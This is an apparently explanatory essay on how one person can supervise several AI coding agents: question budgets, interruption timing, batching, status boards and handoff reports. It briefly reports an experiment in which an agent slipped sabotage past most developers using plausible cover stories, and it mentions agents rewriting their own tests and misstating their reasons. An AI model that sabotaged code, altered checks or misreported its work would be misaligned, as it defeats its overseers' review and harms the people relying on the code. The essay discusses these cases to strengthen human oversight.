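A cap limits how many questions an agent asks but doesn't improve which ones it asks. Zhang and colleagues added a review step in which the same model checks each proposed question against a memory containing the user's replies and a summary of the agent's findings. The model then approves the question, replaces it with a better one, or blocks it. With the same budget, the review reduced the demand on the user's attention by a further 13% and lowered the reward by 0.8 points. It removed 20% of the questions with low value scores but only 5% of those with high scores. Without the memory, it blocked good and bad questions alike.

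In online shopping, the review wrongly blocked some questions because the answer seemed to be on the product page. A list of available waist sizes, for example, does not tell the agent which size the shopper wears. When the researchers required a specific reason for every block, three models gained 5.2 points. The same change seemed to make results worse in retail during development, so they did not use it there. Even with no limit on questions, agents in online shopping discovered only 31% of what the shoppers had kept back. Asking too little was the larger problem there, and a question budget cannot fix it.

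Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of the value-of-information method. On its own, it did not reduce demands on attention. Under the same budget, its questions scored 8.8 points lower for value on a 100-point scale than those of agents that had only the budget, and it earned 4.6 fewer reward points for the same amount of attention. The adapted version measured how much an answer would reduce uncertainty but left out how much it would improve the result, which is the main idea of Dong and colleagues' original method, so these results do not refute their work. They do suggest that the calculation is hard to transfer from games with known rewards to open-ended work. A budget with a memory check is cruder but relies less on the agent's judgement.

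### A question that is cheap to answer

Suppose the payment session needs to know about refunds for old orders. It could send this:

> I found some legacy handling in the payment code that may conflict with the migration. There are a few ways to approach this. How would you like me to proceed?

Or it could send this:

> Do refunds still need to work for orders paid through the old library? If so, I'll keep the old refund code for those orders; otherwise, I'll remove it. Customers can still return 340 of these orders, so I suggest keeping it. I'm converting the other files in the meantime.

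The first message is shorter but takes much more time and attention to answer. The operator has to open the session, find the conflict and work out the options, which could take ten minutes and make them lose track of the design document's argument. The second takes perhaps 30 seconds, because the agent has looked up what it could and left only the decision that the operator has to make. Someone who reads it on a phone can reply with one word, and knows that work is continuing in the meantime.

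In the study by Zhang and colleagues, a question gets a high value score only if the answer is missing from the conversation, the agent cannot look it up, the task needs it and the user can supply it. One of their agents asked a customer to confirm the only order they had, which does not meet these conditions. Another proposed a replacement product, which only the customer could approve.

Two annotators compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions to test whether the cost formula matched people's impressions. When they had a preference, they found the conversation with the higher attention cost more tiring 75% of the time. The value score alone predicted their choice 74% of the time, and reading effort alone 57%, which is hardly better than chance. Needless questions seem to tire people more than clumsy ones. However, the pairs differed little in reading effort, and the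 annotators were reading finished conversations, so the study may underestimate how much a confusing question bothers someone in the middle of other work.

The suggested answer in the second message saves time, but the operator may accept it without thinking, as people do with permission requests. Including the figure of 340 orders lets the operator check the suggestion. For a decision with more at stake, the agent could list only the options and their consequences, though the operator would take longer to reply.

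## Should messages arrive at once, at a pause or in batches?

Even a question that takes 30 seconds to answer does more harm in the middle of a sentence than at the end of a page. McFarlane (2002), in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, sorted the ways of timing a message into four methods. His example was a person who steers an unmanned aircraft while eight software agents watch for events that could affect the mission. An operator with four coding sessions and a design document is in a similar position.

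| Method | When the person deals with the message | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | As soon as the agent sends it | The refund question covers the document until the operator answers |
| Negotiated | When the person chooses, after a brief announcement | A small mark appears, and the operator opens the question after finishing the paragraph |
| Mediated | When another program judges that the moment is right | Software holds the question until the operator stops typing |
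| Scheduled | At times fixed in advance | All waiting questions appear on the hour and the half hour |

An ordinary banner is closer to negotiated than to immediate, because it appears at once but people can ignore it.

### Testing the four methods

McFarlane had 36 people play a video game in which diplomats jump from an embassy and the player moves stretcher-bearers to catch them. Each diplomat had to bounce three times, in three places, to be saved. During each round of four and a half minutes, the player also received 80 small puzzles, each of which required matching a shape by form or colour. A puzzle covered the game, which kept running.

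Every player used all four methods. In the negotiated version, a 0.15-second flash signaled each new puzzle, and players could switch between the puzzles and the game as they liked. The mediated version counted the diplomats in the air and usually held puzzles back until few were in the air. The scheduled version delivered the waiting puzzles every 25 seconds.

| Goal | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
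| Saving diplomats | Negotiated | Scheduled |
| Few switches between tasks | Scheduled | Immediate |
| Solving puzzles correctly | Any except immediate | Immediate |
| Leaving no puzzle undone | Immediate or mediated | Scheduled or negotiated |
| Solving puzzles promptly | Immediate | Scheduled or negotiated |
| Players' preference | Negotiated or mediated | Immediate or scheduled |

McFarlane concluded that negotiation is the best general choice unless small delays are critical, in which case immediate delivery is better. Seventeen players liked the negotiated version best, but nine ranked it third or last. Players' ratings of their own skill did not predict how well they did, but they tended to play the game best with their favourite method. An operator may therefore learn more from trying several settings than from general advice.

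Scheduled delivery probably did poorly largely because of the game. About seven puzzles arrived in every 25 seconds, and players had to solve them all before they could return to the game, where diplomats kept falling. A design document doesn't change while its writer is away, so the timing of messages may matter less to a writer than it did to these players. McFarlane called his guidelines tentative because he had not studied people at work and his two tasks were unrelated.

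He also noticed that some players who opened the queue of puzzles could not leave it until it was empty, although the negotiated version let them go back at any time. This was an observation, not a statistical result, but an operator who opens one session's question and sees three more may also feel compelled to answer them all.

### Waiting for a breakpoint

A breakpoint is a moment between two steps of a person's task, when an interruption does less harm. The idea comes from psychologists who showed people videos of everyday activities, such as folding clothes or washing dishes, and asked them to mark where one step ended and the next began. Viewers largely agreed, often to within a second. Iqbal and Bailey (2010), in *Oasis*, describe three sizes of breakpoint in computer work:

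| Breakpoint | Example in programming | Possible equivalent in writing |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse | Leaving the code to use a media player | Leaving the document to read the news |
| Medium | Moving to another file in the same project | Starting a new section |
| Fine | Stopping editing to run the code | Finishing a sentence |

Larger breakpoints reduce the interruption cost more, but they come less often, so messages wait longer.

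Oasis is a program that finds these moments automatically. Another program, such as an e-mail client, sends it a request to hold a message until the next coarse, medium or fine breakpoint. Oasis then follows the user's actions and signals when its statistical models detect one. It can detect coarse breakpoints from events the operating system already reports, but for medium and fine ones it needs an add-on in the program the person is using. Iqbal and Bailey built add-ons only for a diagram editor and a programming tool. Similar software would need access to the operator's word processor to hold the refund question until the end of a paragraph, and the payment session doesn't have that access.

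Several experiments support waiting for a pause. *On the need for attention-aware systems* (Bailey and Konstan, 2006) measured the effects of interruptions on 50 people. When notifications interrupted a task, the largest effects were a 27% increase in the time taken to finish it, twice as many errors and twice as much anxiety, according to the summary in *Oasis*. An earlier laboratory experiment by Adamczyk and Bailey found that people interrupted at random moments felt more time pressure and frustration, while people interrupted only between tasks avoided both.

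In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments* (2005), Iqbal and Bailey estimated people's mental workload at each boundary within a task. They then compared interruptions at the boundaries with the lowest workload, at those with the highest and at random moments. People resumed the task faster and felt less annoyed after interruptions at the lowest-workload boundaries.

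In the early breakpoint experiments, researchers located the pauses beforehand and triggered the messages by hand. Iqbal and Bailey later used software to find the breakpoints, in work first reported in *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling* (2007). The software detected breakpoints reasonably well but had trouble telling the types apart. People were still less frustrated than with immediate delivery and responded faster once a message appeared. The best type of breakpoint depended on how relevant the message was to the work in progress.

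### Waiting, but only up to a limit

Someone absorbed in a document may not pause for an hour. Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani (2005), in *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, studied a compromise called bounded deferral. If the person is busy when a message arrives, the software holds it until they are free or a set time has passed, whichever comes first.

In one study, 113 Microsoft employees set rules for when software should count them as busy, based on which program they were using and whether anyone was talking nearby. Over three working days, the software recorded 4,803 busy periods, which lasted 43 seconds on average and mostly ended within two minutes.

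If messages arrive at random, the mean and spread of the recorded busy periods imply an average wait of about 53 seconds, slightly more than the average period. Horvitz and colleagues treat the length of these periods as an upper limit on the wait, since a message can arrive partway through one, but a message is also more likely to arrive during a long period than a short one. The average wait is still short, so the argument for waiting still holds.

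Horvitz and colleagues then used logs to calculate how deferral would have affected one week of e-mail for two of their coworkers. If alerts could be held for up to four minutes, the number arriving during busy periods would have fallen from 20 to four for one person and from 80 to none for the other. Nobody actually experienced these delays, and the counts depended on each person's definition of busy. A rule that counts someone as free whenever they switch programs will produce many free moments, but a writer who looks up a fact for ten seconds is still holding an argument in mind.

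How long should the limit be? Achloptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, add up what each possible limit would cost:

expected cost = (chance that no pause comes in time) × (interruption cost + cost of the full delay) + (chance that a pause comes earlier) × (average cost of the delay until then)

Choosing whether to wait for a pause is simple if interrupting a free person costs nothing and a pause is equally likely to come in any minute. Waiting another minute then makes sense as long as the added delay costs less than the chance of a pause in that minute times the cost of interrupting someone who is busy.

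Suppose the operator pauses every 20 minutes on average, a 5% chance each minute, and loses five minutes to an interruption between pauses. Waiting another minute for a pause then saves up to 0.25 operator-minutes on average (5% of five). If the operator loses 0.1 minutes for every minute each blocked session waits, as in the earlier examples, the software should hold the messages while one or two sessions are blocked. When a third blocks, the loss rises to 0.3 operator-minutes a minute, and the software should interrupt at once.

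If each extra minute of delay does the same harm, there is no reason to wait ten minutes for a pause and then interrupt anyway. Either interrupting at once or waiting for the pause would be better. A time limit is useful when delay suddenly becomes more harmful, for example because the team will release the login code at three o'clock. In practice, it also protects against software that fails to recognise a pause.

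### Experiments with phones and e-mail

Batching means holding messages back and delivering them together at set times. *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 237 smartphone owners in India. After a week of normal use, an app controlled each person's notifications for two weeks, delivering them on one of three schedules or blocking them entirely. The schedules were as usual, every hour, and three times a day (9am, 3pm and 9pm). People could still open any app to check for messages. Each evening they answered questions about their day.

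| Average rating | As usual | Every hour | Three times a day | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupted by notifications (1 to 7) | 2.86 | 2.39 | 2.32 | 2.07 |
| Inattention (1 to 5) | 2.52 | 2.40 | 2.08 | 2.59 |
| Stress (1 to 7) | 2.81 | 2.64 | 2.42 | 2.94 |
| Productivity (1 to 7) | 4.37 | 4.71 | 4.94 | 4.50 |
| Missing important notifications (1 to 7) | 2.74 | 3.23 | 3.62 | 3.47 |
| Anxiety (1 to 7) | 2.68 | 2.75 | 2.89 | 3.17 |

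Receiving notifications in three batches a day made people more attentive and less stressed. They also felt more productive, but they worried more about missing something. Hourly batches made people feel less interrupted but had no other clear benefit. People who received no notifications felt the least interrupted and the most anxious, and they were no more attentive than those who received them as usual.

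Fitz and colleagues measured more than 20 outcomes without adjusting their comparisons for the number of tests, so a few differences may be due to chance. They also left out 108 people who answered too few of the surveys, though people with altered notifications were no more likely to drop out than the others. They did not measure how much work people did.

Kushlev and Dunn (2014) asked 124 adults to check e-mail only three times a day for one week and as often as they liked for another (*Checking Email Less Frequently Reduces Stress*). People reported less daily stress in the restricted week. They checked more often than instructed that week, averaging 4.5 times a day, compared with 12.5 in the other week, according to The New Republic's *You'll Be Less Stressed If You Check Your Email Less Frequently*. About two thirds were students, according to UBC Psychology's *Checking your email less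 can help reduce stress*, and many of those students may have had no boss waiting for a reply.

Kushlev and Dunn explain in *Stop Checking Email So Often* that people were also supposed to keep their mailboxes open and their alerts on in the unrestricted week, and to keep their mailboxes closed in the restricted week. The benefit may therefore have come partly from the missing alerts, not only from fewer checks.

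Evidence from offices is less encouraging. In a 2016 field study of office workers' e-mail habits, Gloria Mark and colleagues found no evidence that batching made people less stressed. The workers chose their own habits, so those with the most stressful jobs may have been the ones who took up batching. But people who choose to batch may differ from volunteers who do it for a week because a researcher asked them to.

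Turning notifications off and relying on memory is not clearly better either. In a two-week study by Iqbal and Horvitz (2010), people preferred keeping their e-mail alerts, despite the interruptions, to having to check for new messages themselves.

None of these experiments involved AI agents, and this matters most when considering how long a message can wait. Somebody who sends an e-mail usually goes on with other work, but a blocked coding session sits idle. Under the best schedule in the phone experiment, a session that blocked just after nine in the morning would wait until three in the afternoon, and one that blocked just after nine in the evening would wait overnight. Hourly batches would suit agents better, but they did little for people's stress or attention. Zhang and colleagues did experiment with agents, but they limited the number of questions, not when users saw them.

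### Calculating an interval

An operator can estimate a reasonable interval from three numbers. The following formula and values are an illustration, not a result from these experiments.

- s is the fixed cost of stopping for a batch, in minutes, however many messages it contains.
- λ is the number of messages that arrive each minute.
- w is the cost of keeping one message waiting for one minute.

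If the operator looks at messages every T minutes, stopping costs s / T a minute. Messages that arrive evenly wait half the interval on average, so delay costs λwT / 2 a minute. Together:

cost per minute = s / T + λwT / 2

A longer interval reduces the first part and increases the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives:

T = √(2s / (λw))

With the earlier figures, the operator loses five minutes to each interruption, six messages arrive an hour (λ = 0.1), and ten minutes of agent time are worth one minute of the operator's (w = 0.1). T is then √1,000, or about 32 minutes.

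| Delivery | Cost of stopping per hour | Cost of delay per hour | Total in operator-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each message at once | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Every 15 minutes | 20 | 4.5 | 24.5 |
| Every 32 minutes | 9.5 | 9.5 | 19 |
| Every hour | 5 | 18 | 23 |
| Every two hours | 2.5 | 36 | 38.5 |

The table omits the time spent answering because that time is roughly the same in every row. The exact interval matters little, since no more than 21 operator-minutes an hour are lost at any interval from 20 to 50 minutes.

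Delivering batches at pauses would save more time than adjusting the interval between them. If the operator reaches a pause every 20 minutes, and stopping then takes one minute instead of five, the total falls to nine minutes, with three for stopping and six for delay.

The result depends heavily on w, which is also the hardest number to know. Batching at the best interval beats immediate answers only if w is below λs / 2, or 0.25 here. Equivalently, immediate answers are better if the best interval would collect fewer than two messages. For someone who values two minutes of agent time as much as one of their own, w is 0.5. The formula then gives an interval of 14 minutes, but batching would take up 42 operator-minutes an hour, against 30 for immediate answers.

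### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses a fixed rate of six messages an hour, but a blocked agent sends nothing more until it gets an answer. Suppose every message stops the session that sent it, and a working session sends one at random, every 40 minutes on average. With batches every 32 minutes, each session would be idle about 31% of the time. The operator would see only about four messages an hour, because the agents would get less done.

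A blocked session can also lose no more than its own time. If four sessions sat idle for an hour, they would lose the equivalent of 24 operator-minutes at the assumed value, which is less than the 30 that immediate answers take. An operator who values agent time this little would do better to leave the sessions idle than to answer every message at once. Most people who run four agents probably value the agents' time more highly, at least when a deadline is near, and should use a larger w and a shorter interval.

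The harm from a delay doesn't grow at a steady rate either. A session with other files to convert loses no time until it runs out of them, but one that has gone ahead on a guess may have more work to redo with every minute that passes.

A message should bypass the batch if harm will continue until the operator acts, regardless of how serious the decision is. If the payment session reports that its last change has stopped customers from paying, the operator needs to know at once. A request to delete records deserves more care than most messages, but it can wait for the batch because nothing happens to the records in the meantime.

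If one of the six hourly messages bypasses the batch, the total rises from 19 to about 22 operator-minutes. If three do, it reaches 28, and almost none of the benefit of batching remains. Agents that mark their own messages as urgent could easily cause this, so the operator should set the conditions for bypassing the batch.

### Batched reviews or quick replies?

Osmani recommends letting finished work pile up and reviewing it all at once. In his experience, checking four agents in one sitting takes much less effort than checking one, leaving, and coming back later with the details forgotten. He also advises giving agents more freedom between reviews, having them prove routine points with tests or screenshots, and sometimes closing the laptop to think about a single problem away from the agents.

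The advice fits the calculation and is most convincing for finished sessions, because their code doesn't get worse during an hour's wait and reading two changes together may reveal that they conflict. But batching saves fewer mental switches than it appears to. Although the operator returns to the document once instead of four times, they still have to understand four tasks, and may find it harder to resume writing after a long review than after a short answer.

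Immediate replies are better when the answer is short and the agent can do nothing without it. They also suit operators whose own work is undemanding. If an interruption loses the operator one minute instead of five, because they are only clearing e-mail, answering each message at once leads to a loss of six operator-minutes an hour, compared with 8.5 for the best-timed batches. The same person could sensibly batch messages while writing in the morning and answer them as they arrive during lighter work in the afternoon.

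An operator can also treat the two kinds of message differently. Blocking questions could wait for the next pause, for up to perhaps 20 minutes, while finished work waits for the next of two daily reviews, one before lunch and one at the end of the day. A session that finishes at ten would then sit idle until noon unless the operator had given it a second task in advance.

Permission requests are the least suited to large batches. In the study by Ancker and colleagues, clinicians accepted fewer reminders when more appeared in a single visit. Ten requests in a row could have the same effect on an operator, who may approve the last few just to get back to the document.

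## What should a status board and a report show?

An operator who leaves questions until the next pause must then find out which session to open. A status board shows the current state of every session on one screen. It does not show how each session got there, so an operator who has been away for an hour or more also needs a written report of what the agents did, what they assumed and what they could not finish.

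### A display that can wait

A peripheral display presents information at the edge of a person's attention, where they can take it in without stopping work. In *Designing Calm Technology* (1995), Mark Weiser and John Seely Brown called technology calm if information can stay in the background and move to the centre of attention when the person needs it. Drivers, for example, rarely listen to their engine but notice an unusual noise at once. One of their examples of calm technology was a plastic string, about eight feet long, that the artist Natalie Jeremijenko had hung from a small motor on an office ceiling. Data passing through the office network made the motor twitch, so the string whirled when the network was busy and barely moved when it was quiet.

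The operator with the design document could have a narrow strip on a second monitor that shows one mark for each session. When the login session blocks, its mark turns yellow and stays yellow. The operator may see the change at once but still finish the paragraph first. This resembles McFarlane's negotiated method, except that the mark stays in view.

But a string can show only one quantity. A question about two possible repairs has to be written out, and the operator has to look away from the document to read it. A board therefore works best in layers: a strip that shows whether any session needs the operator, a list that explains why, and the session itself.

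A peripheral display also doesn't help an operator who isn't near it. Ten of the 14 developers interviewed by Long and colleagues kept every session where they could see it at a glance, but they often missed updates once they turned away. An operator who goes to lunch still needs a phone alert for anything urgent.

### What belongs in each row

At 10:40, a board for the four sessions might look like this:

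| Session | State | Reason | In this state for | Last completed step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login bug | Blocked | Which of two repairs to use | 18 minutes | 18 minutes ago |
| Missing tests | Possibly stalled | Waiting for its database to start | 12 minutes | 22 minutes ago |
| Slow page | Finished, not reviewed | Has found a cause and changed the code | 31 minutes | 31 minutes ago |
| Payment library | Running | Converting files; one question can wait | 40 minutes | 20 seconds ago |

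*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for this information. Agents send short messages to a status server, and boards read the current states from it. The proposal is a first working draft that no standards body has endorsed, and its sample board uses invented data. It is still a useful checklist because it defines each state and who may set it.

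The reason column shows the operator why a session stopped without having to open it. The draft has separate states for tasks that need information, further authorisation or a person's approval. Each state change can include a short reason, such as a need to clarify a time period. The operator can then see that the login session needs a preference while another session needs a password.

A status board may need more than one word per session. Gosmar and colleagues describe an agent's state along five independent dimensions. Three matter most for coding: whether the agent is available, whether it is working normally, and how far each task has got. The other two are whose turn it is in a group conversation and whether someone has restricted the agent. A session can be available and busy with its task but slow because its model provider has limited its requests. If the board shows only "running",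 the operator can't see this and might interrupt the session to look for a fault that isn't there.

Time in the current state and time since the last sign of life measure different things. The login session's 18 minutes in its current state show how much working time has been lost to the delay. The payment session's last sign of life was 20 seconds ago, so the operator can still trust its "running" status. If a session's computer loses its connection, the board may keep displaying the last state it received. The draft recommends keeping that state visible but marking it as stale.

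Rows should be ordered by how much harm or delay waiting would cause. Sorting by waiting time alone would put the slow page first, although its finished code can wait for review without harm. A session that reports continuing harm belongs at the top, followed by blocked sessions that have no other work, then failed and possibly stalled ones, then finished work. Running sessions can go at the bottom. But rows that keep changing places are hard to take in at a glance, because the operator can't learn where each session is. The sample board in the draft avoids this problem by pairing a table sorted by need with a strip that has one coloured segment for each agent. Each state has a text label as well as a colour, so the operator can read the board without relying on colour.

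The draft is also less suitable for one person because it bans prompts, outputs and user data from status messages, and limits reasons to a short code and a neutral description. These rules keep confidential material off a server that many people in a company may be able to read. An operator working alone would rather see the whole question and answer it from the list, as in Anthropic's agent view.

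### Telling a slow session from a stalled one

A dead session cannot report that it is dead, so the status server has to infer this from silence. Under the draft, an agent promises to send a signal, called a heartbeat, at a fixed interval between one second and five minutes. If nothing arrives for two and a half intervals, the server marks the agent as unreachable:

silence > 2.5 × heartbeat interval

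With a signal every ten seconds, the board shows a crash after 25 seconds, but at the longest permitted interval it takes twelve and a half minutes. This wait allows for one lost signal and some network delay.

Heartbeats do not reveal a stuck session, because the part of the program that sends them may keep running while the agent waits for a command that will never end. Gosmar and colleagues therefore add an optional counter that goes up whenever the agent completes a step, such as a model or tool call. If the agent has a task in progress and the counter does not change for a set time, the server marks the session as stalled. Tasks waiting for a person's input or approval do not count as in progress, so a blocked session is not marked as stalled.

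The missing-tests session on the board above has gone 22 minutes without completing a step, exceeding the ten-minute limit. A shorter limit would catch a hanging command sooner but also flag a long test run that is going well. Gosmar and colleagues recommend setting the limit for each agent and type of task, and letting the agent report what it is waiting for.

The counter has a serious flaw because it keeps rising even when an agent is stuck in a loop. An agent that tries the same failing repair 50 times completes at least 50 steps, so the board shows healthy progress. A maximum duration for the task, which the draft also allows, would eventually expose the loop, but someone has to guess that duration in advance. A board could also check for signs of repetition, such as the same error appearing five times or no additional test passing in half an hour. Neither sign is conclusive, so "possibly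 stalled" is a better label than "stalled".

### An experiment with a board, a planner and a log

Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot, a program that runs beside a developer's existing coding tools. Its planner suggests which tasks can run in parallel and which would touch the same files or depend on each other's results. Its logger records each session and writes summaries. Its board groups tasks under "Done", "Running Now" and "Next" and updates about every two and a half seconds.

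The board uses a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the session logs, so agents don't have to declare their own state. The model looks for long inactivity, errors, requests for input, and messages in which the agent reports that it has finished. For the first three, the task's card turns yellow, blinks and shows a one-line explanation. A completion message turns the card green and prompts the developer to check the result. Developers answer questions and inspect work in the original session, which they can open from the card. A blinking card is harder to ignore than Weiser and Brown's string, and someone writing a document next to it might prefer a card that changes colour once and doesn't blink.

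In August 2026, 16 developers at Microsoft tested ParallelPilot. Each worked on two small projects, a dating application and a shopping application, using ParallelPilot for one and GitHub Copilot alone for the other. The researchers varied the order and the pairing of tools and projects. Developers had 20 minutes per project to work on six tickets, or written requests for a change. Some tickets affected the same file, some depended on others, and one called for a product decision.

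| Average result | Copilot alone | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets finished, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets finished per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Developers who finished all six | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Clear picture of overall progress (1 to 7) | 3.44 | 6.06 |
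| Mental effort of tracking agents (1 to 7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Disruption from switching sessions (1 to 7) | 4.50 | 2.69 |
| Feeling in control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

Developers finished tickets 63% faster with ParallelPilot and found the sessions much easier to follow. They were also much better at noticing when an agent needed them. The gains in control and in redirecting agents were small and not statistically significant, though an experiment with only 16 people could have missed a modest improvement.

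The 63% figure is for the whole package, including both the planner and the board. Long and colleagues compared how much each person's ratings and output improved. People who reported larger gains in planning and coordination also tended to have larger gains in tickets per minute, with a rank correlation of 0.62. Reported gains in monitoring were correlated with feeling more efficient, but not significantly with finishing more tickets. Correlations among 16 people cannot establish a cause, but these suggest that the planner, which keeps agents from colliding, may have raised output more than the board did. An operator who adds only a board can more reasonably expect to feel calmer than to finish more work.

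The measured benefit may be too low because anyone who finished all six tickets early had no more to do, and six of the eight developers who used ParallelPilot first said they applied its lessons when they later worked without it. It may also be higher than it would be in ordinary work, because the people who built the tool also tested it, the developers did not have to review or merge any code, and 20 minutes leaves little time to forget what a session was doing. All but one of the developers called themselves beginners or somewhat experienced at running sessions in parallel, so people with established methods might gain less.

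The developers also sat in front of three screens with nothing else to do. The experiment therefore tests how well people supervise agents as their main job, and we can't tell from it whether a board helps someone who looks at it between paragraphs of a design document.

Some of the developers' comments help explain why control did not improve. Two said that switching between windows in their usual setup forced them to reconstruct what each agent was doing, which helped them remember it. Another described using the board as "giving up my internal representation". A fourth felt inclined to keep the work moving and became less likely to question an agent closely. Long and colleagues conclude that a board needs to give quick access to the code and the evidence. They also suggest varying the level of detail with the task, because a change to a database's structure deserves a closer look than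 a typo fix.

### The report on return

A board at noon would show that the login session has been blocked since 10:22, but not what happened in the other three sessions during the morning. Hospitals face a similar problem at each change of shift, when the doctor going home has to tell the next one what matters about every patient. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014) tested a fixed structure for these conversations, called I-PASS, in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*. The letters stand for five parts, which translate quite well to agents:

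| Part | In a hospital | In a report on sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How urgently the patient needs attention | Whether anything is causing harm, and which sessions are waiting |
| Patient summary | Why the patient is there and what has happened | What each session set out to do and what it changed |
| Action list | What the next doctor must do | Questions and checks for the operator |
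| Situation awareness | What might go wrong, and what to do then | Assumptions, and how to undo the work if they are wrong |
| Synthesis by receiver | The next doctor repeats the main points | The agent restates the operator's answer before acting on it |

The study covered 10,740 admissions at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. After the hospitals introduced the programme, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, a drop of 23%. Preventable harm fell by 30%, while unpreventable harm stayed about the same, as one would expect if better handovers made the difference. The handover conversations took no longer than before.

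The hospitals also trained staff, observed handovers and ran a campaign to change habits, so the improvement can't be attributed to the order of the five parts alone. The study had no control group, and errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. An agent's report also differs from a doctor's handover because the agent is describing the quality of its own work, while the doctor is describing patients whom someone else will go on to examine. The study is good support for using a fixed structure that puts urgency first and names the next actions, but it provides no evidence that an operator can trust what an agent writes under each heading.

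A report for the operator with four sessions could look like this:

> **Report at 12:00**
>
> Nothing is causing harm now. Two sessions are blocked, one has failed, and one has finished but awaits your review.
>
> **Questions, most consequential first**
>
> 1. The payment session's plan includes deleting 2,100 old payment records that have no backup. It has not touched them. Should it archive them instead?
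> 2. For the login problem, repair A fixes the website and the phone app but signs every customer out once. Repair B fixes only the website. Which do you want?
>
> **Decisions and assumptions**
>
> The payment session kept the old refund code because customers can still return 340 orders.
>
> To fix the slow page, the site now stores prices for five minutes. The session assumed that a price may be that far out of date. If not, you can undo its last change.
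>
> **Evidence**
>
> In the payment session, 212 of 214 tests pass, including three that the session rewrote. Nobody has tried a real payment.
>
> The slow page's average loading time over 20 visits to the test server fell from 4.1 to 0.9 seconds.
>
> **Failures**
>
> The session adding missing tests wrote 14 but has run none of them. The database did not start in three attempts.
>
> In the payment session, two tests of refunds in foreign currencies fail.

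The questions come first so that an operator with only two minutes can restart both blocked sessions. They are ordered by consequence rather than arrival, because a mistake about records without a backup is much harder to undo than a wrong choice between two login fixes. The assumption about prices has its own line because the operator may know something the agent doesn't, such as a rule that the price on the page must match the price at the till.

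The most useful sentences in a report may be the ones about what did not happen. Without them, "wrote 14 tests" sounds like progress and "212 of 214 tests pass" sounds nearly complete. Each statement should link to its source, such as the changed lines or the test output, so that the operator can check it without searching through the session.

A separate model can write the report instead of the agent that did the work. ParallelPilot's logger keeps a full record of events, from which a smaller model writes a medium-length account of decisions and progress, and one-line summaries for the board. The agent therefore does not have to stop and explain its work. Developers rated the logs 5.1 out of 7 for usefulness, well below the board's 6.9, but they had been away for minutes at most. Because the second model works from the record, it could include an action that the agent would have left out.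 It can also leave things out itself, and Long and colleagues did not measure how accurate its summaries were.

### How a tidy summary can mislead

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about how they check what agents produce. The developers took several shortcuts when checking, and a polished report makes each one easier to take.

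Some treated the plan as a reliable account of the work. They had worked to agree on it with the agent, so they checked it carefully and paid little attention to the work that followed. One said he did not care what the agent did "in between". A report that repeats the plan in the past tense would hide any departure from it. The report should list any departures, or state that a comparison of the plan with the changed files found none.

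Passing tests served as proof that the code was correct. One developer thought that, with good enough tests, people would no longer need to look at the code at all. The condition is demanding, as several of the others recognised. Suppose that one in five finished changes has a serious fault, and that the tests catch 70% of the faulty changes and pass all the sound ones. Of 100 changes, 80 sound ones and six faulty ones pass:

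chance of a fault after passing = 6 / (80 + 6) = 7%

The tests have cut the risk from 20% to 7%, which is valuable but doesn't prove the change is sound. If the agent wrote the tests with the same misunderstanding it had when writing the code, they might catch only 30% of faulty changes. Then 14 faulty changes pass and the risk is 15%. If four such changes pass their tests, there is a nearly even chance that at least one has a serious fault. These rates are invented, but they show why a report should mention who wrote the tests and whether the agent changed any.

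Developers also skimmed. One read the agent's reasons, watched its actions and then looked over its summary to confirm that it had done the right thing "based on what it said". Agreement between an agent's reasons and its summary is weak evidence that it did the right thing, because both can contain the same mistake. Another developer estimated that agents were wrong about why they had done something 10% of the time, while sounding just as confident.

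The developers tended to trust the agents most in the areas they knew least. One had released a feature in Go, a language he had not known a month earlier. He had read every line and thought the code "looked legit". Another gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when they agreed. That is a better check than rereading one agent's summary, but models trained on similar data can make the same error.

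Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. Some of the developers they interviewed did read everything, including one who had to explain the code to colleagues in meetings. The study did not measure how often the shortcuts led developers to miss errors. It took place in July and August 2025, 12 of the 17 developers worked at one company, and most of the tasks were small. Developers probably feel more pressure to rely on a summary when tasks are longer.

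In an experiment that Long and colleagues cite, over 100 developers worked with an agent that had inserted sabotage into their code, and 94% failed to detect it. Even when a monitoring program displayed explicit warnings, 56% accepted the malicious code. The most common reason for failure was barely reviewing the code, at 67%, while plausible cover stories accounted for another 22%. Deliberate sabotage is an extreme case, but an agent can explain an honest mistake just as plausibly.

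The evidence section of a report should therefore rely as little as possible on the agent's own description. It can instead include test output, a list of changed files and before-and-after measurements, which all come from other software. For a large change, one developer in the interviews asks the agent for a diagram of how data moves through the program, to check whether the main parts connect correctly. The agent can get the diagram wrong too, but a missing connection is easier to spot in a diagram than in several pages of prose.

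### Reviewing the same kind of work for months

A good format may stop working once the operator has read a hundred reports. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-month study of eight university tutors. Besides teaching, the tutors reviewed students' conversations with an AI learning assistant in a 159-student statistics course, and each had to comment on at least five conversations a week. They read the conversations afterwards, much as an operator reads the record of a finished session.

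Tutors found the task manageable but repetitive. They disliked reading whole conversations and writing the same comment repeatedly, and they were unsure what counted as a good answer. One noticed that he had judged the same kind of behaviour to be a problem in one conversation and the opposite in another.

The tutors' greatest concern was that they could not tell whether their comments changed anything. For most of the study the comments changed nothing, because the lecturer wanted to check their quality before letting them affect the assistant. The researchers used the comments once, in the ninth week, to revise the assistant's instructions, but the tutors still found the effect hard to see.

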